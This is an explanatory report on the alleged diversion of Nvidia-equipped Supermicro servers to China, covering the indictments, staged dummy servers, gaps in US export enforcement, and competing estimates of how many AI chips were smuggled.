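Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1's growth and, as the orders increased, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted.

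The compliance team would naturally ask whether Company-1 had anywhere to run so many machines. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 such servers need about 20 megawatts before cooling, and few buildings in the region can supply that much. A company using the servers itself would therefore own a large data centre or rent space in one. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough space.

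Supermicro began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Gerut notes that Supermicro's outside accountants had resigned in October, the Justice Department was investigating its accounts, and it risked losing its Nasdaq listing. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to carry out the inspection, and worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could see.

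In March 2025, an executive at Company-1 sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders.

### The dummy servers

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China by then, and that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work. The Justice Department says they staged thousands of dummies during the scheme, while Gerut writes that there were hundreds at the August audit.

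According to the indictment, Sun said he would need about 100 people for the preparations, along with forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly somewhere else, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

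Even if all 2,107 units had been real, the audit should have raised questions. To account for $2.5 billion, each would have had to cost nearly $1.2 million, several times the price of an eight-chip server. Company-1 may have bought some of its servers after August, and the auditors may have meant to check only part of the stock, but the gap is large. The units were also in warehouses. AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a company that buys them for its own use will normally want them running soon. A delayed data centre could explain some machines in storage, but storing more than 2,000 would still be strange.

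In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on Company-1's purchases in a "post-shipment verification", an end-use check that BIS carries out after goods have arrived. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly took some of the same dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to Gerut, Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

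The public accounts do not make clear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors call it an attempt to pass the inspection, and they filed the indictment three months later. The alleged preparations show that the defendants expected an inspector to compare labels with a list. A replica with the right sticker can pass that check but would fail if the inspector asked someone to switch it on.

### Shuwei Shao and the Japanese company

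On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese businessman, and links the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Huang had discussed before the Senate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes some of the diversion as "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers".

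Shao owns several companies, and the Justice Department says one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. He allegedly ordered Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers in his own companies' names to hide the real buyers, paid for the servers, and arranged their shipment to China. Prosecutors say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarises the indictment and agency reports. If so, this case is more directly linked than most of the others to the military use that the controls aim to prevent. In most of those cases, the public documents contain little information about the final user.

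A photograph in the indictment, reproduced in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), shows Shao with Liaw during a visit to the manufacturer's California office in early January 2025.

The manufacturer put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw, one of the manufacturer's most senior executives, that it did not have Megaspeed as a customer because Megaspeed would fail its compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The compliance staff had correctly identified Megaspeed as a buyer they should not supply, but checks on the Japanese company might well have found nothing wrong.

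Around 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. In July, according to prosecutors, Liaw told Shao that the manufacturer was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly to "catch up the early market share". Liaw later sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times article about Megaspeed's former chief executive and the suspected sale of banned chips to China, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

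Megaspeed is probably not the Company-1 of the first indictment, although both are in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed was under a hold from February 2025 and could not buy from the manufacturer in its own name, whereas Company-1 was allegedly receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers from the manufacturer that April and May. If they are different companies, the $2.5 billion may not include everything the defendants allegedly diverted.

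### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, describes it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies and concluded that the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Large imports and Chinese customers do not prove smuggling, since renting chips outside China to Chinese customers was generally lawful in those years. A company like Megaspeed is difficult to judge from its purchases because a supplier to a lawful data centre for Chinese clients would place much the same orders as someone collecting servers to send to China.

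Checking whether the chips are still there would distinguish them. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but a catalogue of its equipment lists only about 86,000. Both figures are less well documented than the $4.6 billion, though the first is at least plausible, since it implies a price of about $34,000 a chip. If both are right, some 50,000 chips are unaccounted for. The numbers alone cannot show whether those chips are in China, in warehouses, or in data centres that the catalogue left out.

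Nvidia had tried to check for itself. According to Fortune's coverage of the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because the company would not open some boxes. That was a sensible reason, given what prosecutors say was in Company-1's boxes. Nvidia could stop further sales, but it could not confirm where the chips it had already supplied were, and it had no means of finding them.

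### The replies and the state of the case

Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls and included attempts to get around export control law, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, and Liaw resigned from the board. Charles Liang, the chief executive and another co-founder, wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the three men had deceived the company. Supermicro's independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers how the company oversees export compliance.

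The prosecutors' account partly supports Supermicro. Its compliance staff held shipments, ordered a second audit and refused to supply Megaspeed, and the defendants allegedly went to great trouble to deceive them. But one compliance employee allegedly missed the inspection he or she had come to carry out, and the company kept selling to a customer whose orders had grown enormously.

Supermicro had broken export rules before. Gerut recounts that in 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran six times between 2001 and 2003, through a distributor in Dubai. It paid about $455,000 to three government departments. According to the sentencing memo, the fines were sufficient to deter other companies from similar crimes. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders in that case.

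Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme. Huang promised senators that he would "get to the bottom" of whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips, and the company has so far found no proof that it did. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025, and testified that it continued after Nvidia stopped supplying the company. According to the Associated Press, he resigned over the revelations in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. In the new indictment, prosecutors refer to an "Owner-1" who appears to match Alice Huang's description, but they neither name her nor allege any wrongdoing by her.

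Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is carrying out an internal inquiry.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate the export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion went to China or what Liaw knew. Sun would be an important witness on both questions if he testified.

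Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Each of the three remaining defendants faces up to 20 years in prison on one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and up to five years on each of two other conspiracy counts. Chang and Shao are still at large, and Shao is believed to be in China.

The court had planned to try Liaw in November 2026. According to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), it postponed the trial until March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had sent Supermicro a subpoena that might be relevant to his defence. The superseding indictment, which came after that report, could delay the trial again.

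## Why authorities lose sight of chips after export

In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer inspected what were supposed to be Company-1's servers, but the real ones had allegedly left for China at least four months earlier. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not learned this from its records, because they describe shipments rather than where the goods are now. Sellers often have no legal duty to find out what happens to a server after their customer receives it. BIS also has few officers to send abroad, and they need the host government's cooperation to inspect a warehouse there.

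### What the records contain

Before AI servers leave the United States, the exporter normally files a declaration listing the goods, their quantity and value, the recipient and the destination. BIS and customs officials can search these filings. If the shipment needs a licence, BIS also has the application.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that American export records show cumulative shipments, not current stock. If a Malaysian company received 1,000 servers over two years and then sold 900 of them, the records would still show 1,000 servers delivered to Malaysia.

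The EAR require companies to keep records of their transactions, but not an inventory. The exception is data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Anywhere else, an inspector may have only the shipment totals to compare with the machines in the building. If some are missing, the owner can say that it lawfully sold them or moved them to another site.

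American export declarations also cover only goods leaving the United States. A manufacturer in Taiwan can put Nvidia chips made by TSMC into servers and ship them straight to Malaysia. The EAR may apply to that shipment, but nobody has to declare it in the American system. Even the servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States went from Taiwan to Company-1 in a separate shipment between two foreign countries, and BIS might have had no document of its own about that shipment.

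Payment records are not a much better guide to where chips go. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but the company said that less than 2 per cent came from goods shipped there. Large companies often invoice through a Singapore office and have the goods delivered elsewhere. This is lawful and so common that a Singapore invoice for a server in another country does not raise suspicion.

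No official registry tracks chips by serial number from one owner to the next. In May 2025, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS could not reliably tell where chips ended up after the first export, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). A month later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that BIS could require this under its existing powers.

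The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries closes part of the gap, since BIS will now receive applications for many shipments it previously knew little about. But an application describes only a planned delivery, so unless BIS makes regular reports a condition of the licence, its information can be out of date as soon as the buyer moves the servers.

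### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to testimony by BIS's head of enforcement (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, require proof that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing the conduct was unlawful.

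In most smuggling cases, though, the original seller has made a lawful sale to a buyer outside China, and another company has committed the offence by sending the goods on to China. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them.

A seller who is aware of a high probability that servers are going to China counts as knowing it, and the authorities can infer that awareness from the seller's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them. They don't need an email admitting it. But they must show what the seller knew or avoided learning at the time, so later proof that the servers went to China is not enough.

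BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make a seller suspicious. These include customers who are evasive about how they will use the goods, order equipment that does not suit their business, refuse routine installation or give a freight company's address as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added guidance specific to AI chips, warning sellers about buyers founded after the controls began in October 2022 and data centres that cannot confirm they have enough power and cooling for the servers.

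A seller that sees a red flag has to inquire before going ahead with the sale. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going or by discouraging the customer from saying. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally accept what the customer tells it.

Suppose a server maker sells 200 servers to a large distributor. The distributor sells 20 of them to a reseller it has dealt with for years, and the reseller sells those to a new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that is secretly a front. The server maker checks the distributor and finds a well-known business, and the distributor has no reason to doubt the reseller. Only the reseller deals with the front company, and it is shown a lease, a website and a signed statement that the servers will stay in Malaysia. If these are convincing, all three sellers may have complied with the law,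 and the servers can still leave for China the following week.

The ban on self-blinding would not help much here, because nobody ignored a warning. It bars a company from avoiding information that would normally reach it, but it does not clearly require a server maker to monitor its customers' customers. A cautious lawyer might advise against such monitoring, since whatever the company learned could later count as knowledge.

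Red flags sometimes stop a sale, as the Georgia case shows. But a seller that asks questions can still get false answers, as Supermicro allegedly did about Company-1's leases. The more carefully a front company prepares its documents, the harder it is to show that the seller knew the buyer was a front.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS has to police exports of all dual-use goods, including machine tools, aircraft parts and software as well as chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than they could handle. The largest increases in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) are for enforcement staff.

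| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 figure for officials abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which counted export control officers, so the increase to 25 may partly reflect a broader definition. GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, found that BIS as a whole grew from 403 to 585 positions between fiscal 2013 and 2024 but had no long-term workforce plan.

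CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, and it puts BIS's yearly enforcement budget at $55 million. Peters gives a higher budget of $87 million for fiscal 2025. Even by that figure, if the profit estimate is right, smugglers made more from three deals than BIS had to spend on enforcement for all goods that year.

Congress has not yet settled the 2027 request. The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill on 13 May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod*, 2026). The bill would give BIS the full $450 million, $215 million more than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). A Senate committee draft from November offers $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related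 Agencies, 2027*).

Neither bill has become law. Congress instead passed a stopgap in September to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). On 8 December, House appropriators proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgaps usually keep agencies at about the previous year's spending, so BIS is probably operating on roughly $235 million a year and cannot yet count on money for the 370 new enforcement positions. BIS also may not get the full amount, since Congress provided $235 million of the $303 million the administration requested for fiscal 2026.

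Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. In fiscal 2025, BIS's cases brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, more than three times its enforcement budget. But $95 million of that came from one settlement with Cadence, a large American maker of chip design software. Chip smuggling cases are less likely to bring in that much, because a front company may have almost nothing to seize.

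### End-use checks

BIS carries out pre-licence checks on buyers before deciding whether to allow an export, as well as post-shipment verifications like the one at Company-1. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks. If there were 12 of them throughout the year, each averaged around 135 checks, or two to three a week, on top of travel and paperwork. That leaves little time to inspect a warehouse full of servers.

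The annual report does not separate AI chips from other goods, and BIS does not say how many chips are exported each year, so people outside the government cannot calculate what share officials check. Across all goods, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. That ratio may understate coverage of AI servers, because most of those exports were presumably harmless and one visit can cover thousands of chips. But large buyers take longer to inspect. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs, for example, would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers.

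The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 verifications that BIS had selected for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out.

Staff had not completed the follow-up on time for the other 76, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put a Chinese party with an unsatisfactory result on BIS's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because the software could not alert them to overdue checks. The 23 missed checks are unlikely to have hidden a large diversion of chips, because they covered goods worth only $1.75 million in total, less than the price of nine AI servers. They matter more as evidence that BIS was losing track of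 checks it had already decided to make.

An earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus* (2026), found problems with how BIS chooses what to inspect. It concerned Russia and Belarus rather than China, but the process is much the same. Specialists looked through millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's main guide to high-risk transactions.

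A check might still find a machine tool in place five years after shipment. Even 12 months is a long time for AI servers, because a buyer can send them to China within days of delivery.

### Inspections abroad and the transit countries

American officers must arrange a visit to a warehouse in Malaysia through the US embassy and local authorities, and BIS notifies the foreign government or the company in advance. This process gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as Company-1 allegedly did with its dummy servers.

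If the officer cannot find the company, or the company refuses access, BIS rates the check "unverified". It can then add the company to its public Unverified List, which makes later shipments to the company harder. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 94 unverified and found signs of a violation in 38. Being listed may be a minor inconvenience for a front company that has already sent its servers to China, since its owners can register another company.

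The threat of trade restrictions can push governments to allow end-use checks. China's Ministry of Commerce has to arrange American checks in China, and for years it delayed many of them. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that companies would go on its Unverified List if their government prevented a check for 60 days, and could face much stricter restrictions after another 60. The number of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023, though the end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably explains part of the rise.

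BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's help, but American prosecutors need extradition to bring a suspect from abroad to trial. Getting a foreign reseller's records also usually requires local cooperation. Much of the enforcement therefore depends on the countries the chips pass through.

Smugglers can hide diverted chips among the large volume of lawful trade in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia has many new data centres, and Singapore is a regional centre for shipping and corporate headquarters, so server deliveries to either country are normal.

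Singapore's export control law follows lists of strategic goods agreed by groups of countries. Its government has said it has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it expects companies to take them into account and will act against deception. The fraud charges it brought in February 2025 fit that policy.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. It described the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods. The ministry also noted that exporters must already give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item if they know or reasonably suspect that it will be misused.

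The permit rule gives Malaysian officials their own grounds to stop a shipment, even without a request from an American agency. It is probably most useful against companies that want to keep trading legally in Malaysia. Smugglers willing to hide servers in unmarked boxes are unlikely to apply for a permit, so customs officers still have to find the boxes. The rule applies when chips leave or pass through Malaysia, and it does not create a running count of chips inside the country.

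Thailand's 2019 law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction was not written for commercial AI servers, and Thailand has no widely known equivalent of Malaysia's permit rule. The Georgia case did not test the Thai authorities, because the orders failed before any servers reached the country.

The United States is trying to get more help from such governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, recent trade agreements require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. CSIS recommends posting more attachés abroad and sharing data with Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is the least promising of the three, because its government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions.

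BIS's new licence requirement for Southeast Asia depends less on foreign cooperation, because officials can question a buyer before the servers ship. But it gives BIS more work. The agency handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days to process each one. The exception for qualifying American-owned buyers should keep some of the largest data centre projects out of the queue, leaving officials more time to review unfamiliar companies.

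### How the known cases came to light

CSIS argues that better intelligence and investigation will do more against smuggling than mandatory tracking features in chips. BIS's leaders point to the Supermicro indictment as a success for conventional enforcement when asking Congress for money. The known cases partly support these arguments, but the public record often leaves out what first drew investigators' attention.

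| Case | What helped expose or stop it | Time from first alleged shipment to charges |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | A failed check on a buyer in Singapore; messages on seized phones | 34 months |
| Singapore fraud case | An anonymous tip | Unclear |
| Hao Global | First lead unclear | About 12 months, to Hsu's guilty plea |
| Janford Realtor | First lead unclear; officers stopped two shipments | 13 months |
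| Northern Georgia | Checks by the server company and chipmaker; messages | Nothing shipped; 29 months from the first order |
| Supermicro | Company audits and holds; a post-shipment check; messages and camera footage | Roughly two years |

In the ALX case, according to press accounts of the complaint, an American officer in Singapore went looking for a company that had supposedly bought $28 million of servers and did not find it at its address. A post-shipment check can turn up this kind of discrepancy, but the alleged exports continued until July 2025. In the Supermicro case, the official check came only after the August audit had approved thousands of units, and it is unclear whether the check led to the charges.

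Several of the cases include messages, which are often the best evidence of what the defendants knew. But agents normally need a suspect before they can search a phone, so messages are more useful for proving a diversion than for discovering one. Tips and sellers' checks can identify a suspect. Nvidia says its due diligence has led to prosecutions, although the public accounts of these cases mostly do not show how.

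The delay in bringing charges is the bigger problem for export controls. In the American cases with completed shipments, charges took between one and almost three years, and Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in that time. A buyer in China could train several models before anyone appeared in court. Officers in the Florida case stopped two shipments before export, but none of these prosecutions is known to have recovered chips that had reached China.

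It is too early to judge whether more money will make conventional enforcement work better. BIS's enforcement budget rose by 40 per cent between fiscal 2025 and 2026, but the inspector general says cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. Even if investigators knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out who was using it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

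American enforcement may also be less effective than the known cases suggest. Most of these cases involved people or companies in the United States, whose phones, bank accounts and warehouses American agents could search with a warrant. If smugglers bought servers built in Taiwan through a company in Malaysia and never used an American supplier or bank, American agents would have far less to search, and BIS might have no record of the sale.

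## How many chips have been smuggled

Researchers usually have no record of sales hidden from American agencies, so every total for smuggled chips is an estimate. The most detailed one, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. It is roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

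Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled at two points where smuggling might be noticed, then averaged the results. The first is diversion, when a chip leaves the lawful supply chain. The second is when it reaches a buyer in China, which Epoch calls resale even if the buyer arranged the whole journey. Epoch used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total, producing a spread of possible answers. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

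### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming (two entries) | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| A broker called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Total, as published | 157,000 | 282,000 |

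Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of the total, and both entries are uncertain. The Super Micro entry counts as diverted all $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought, and assumes that half the chips were B200s. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China would be only about 29,000 H100e at the same rate. But the indictment also alleges that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went there, so Epoch AI varies the diverted amount from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

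The Megaspeed entry is weaker. It covers about 50,000 imported GPUs that are missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's equipment. Nobody has shown that they are in China, and the simulation allows for anything from none to all of them being there.

The Aperia and Li Ming entries total $390 million, the same amount as the Singapore fraud case, so they probably represent that case. The final destination of those servers is unclear too. For the Houston case, the list includes only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal indicates reached China. The court papers mention 7,000 or more chips, but Epoch AI leaves out attempts that it knows failed.

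### Allowing for undetected smuggling

The next step is to divide the number of chips in known cases by the share of all smuggled chips they represent. If journalists and investigators have found a quarter of the smuggled chips, the true total is four times what they found. That share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

Before dividing, Epoch AI discounts the cases for chips that may not have reached China and for reports that may be wrong. The effect can be approximated using the midpoints of the ranges, about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 for everything else gives roughly 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total to about 153,000.

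| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total from the discounted 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discounts explain most of the difference between that median and the 1.1 million in the table. The rest may be because the simulation draws from whole ranges rather than midpoints.

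Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, while a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The difference is fairly minor because both ranges have the same low end and nearly the same median, and low detection rates produce the very large totals. Lowering the ceiling from 80 to 60 per cent would mainly raise the smallest totals.

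The bigger problem is that little evidence supports any detection rate. The researchers took guidance from the rates for tax evasion, which they put at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, which they put at 33 per cent. They argue that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable. In the ALX case, for example, the alleged exports went back almost three years. But tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they usually miss, and BIS has published nothing comparable for AI chips.

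Dividing by a single rate also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. Large schemes may be easier to find, since they involve more people, more money and more suspicious orders. In that case, investigators could have found most of the smuggled chips while missing most of the smugglers, and the true total would be lower than this estimate. But one undiscovered scheme the size of Super Micro's would add 141,000 H100e to the total.

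### Estimating sales inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which multiply to around 120,000 chips. The two low ends give about 8,000 chips and the two high ends give 1.8 million. The simulation rarely draws both low ends or both high ends together, but the wide ranges still make the resale estimate even less certain than the diversion estimate.

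For 2025 the researchers widened their range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had counted them that year. They also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. The Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

The simulation also assumes that some variation in sales is common to the whole market and some is specific to each vendor. If each vendor's sales varied independently, good and bad years would cancel out and the total would look too precise, whereas applying one average to every vendor would make the total vary too widely.

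The last adjustment is for chips that never pass through a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that middlemen handle about 82 per cent of the trade, partly because all the known diversion cases involved them. But journalists can find vendors more easily than large companies with private channels, because vendors have to advertise for customers. Epoch AI acknowledges this and gives a range of 57 to 96 per cent for the middlemen's share.

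Estimates based on press reports of the number of vendors could be too high, because several vendors may be offering the same stock or selling it to one another. They could also be too low, because other vendors may deal only with people they know. The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight because indictments state quantities. The combined median is still 660,000, closer to the other estimate's median of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate's 530,000. This is because Epoch AI averaged individual draws from the simulation, not the two medians. Each estimate has a long tail of very high results, and averaging a draw from one tail with an ordinary draw from the other estimate still gives a high number. This happens often enough to raise the combined median.

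Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if they tend to be wrong for different reasons. But they share some evidence. Both include the same five press cases, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly named Supermicro as the maker of the servers. This overlap does not cause double counting in the final total, because the estimates are averaged, not added, but the published interval is probably too narrow.

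Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. That is a little too strong, because its model gives about a 5% chance that the total was below 290,000.

By the same estimate, about 280,000 chips arrived in 2025, up from 169,000 in 2024. Grunewald and Aird's central forecast of 5,500 chips for 2025 was therefore almost certainly much too low. They had assumed that legal sales would continue under the rules of the time, but BIS tightened those rules two weeks later.

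### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation modeled the same two routes as the 2023 forecast: shell companies and cloud companies acting as fronts. Erich Grunewald worked on both studies.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the count to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The table uses H100e throughout, with Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate and 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

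| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |
| Main inputs | Press reports from 2024 | CNAS; Financial Times; Super Micro case | Indictments; press reports; vendor ranges from CNAS |

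The three estimates are close to one another, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and sales ranges from CNAS too. All three depend on a few newspaper investigations. Grunewald, his CNAS co-author Tim Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria also gave feedback on Epoch's report. If the original vendor ranges are wrong, all three totals could be wrong in the same direction.

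Much of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. A B200 counts for about 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 trade, a larger share than ChinaTalk does. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 of CNAS's chips as H100s, although about a third of them were A100s in CNAS's model. Correcting that would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk's interval is probably too wide, because it was made by adding the two years' low ends together and their high ends together, which assumes that both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

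A single case can change the estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro indictment.

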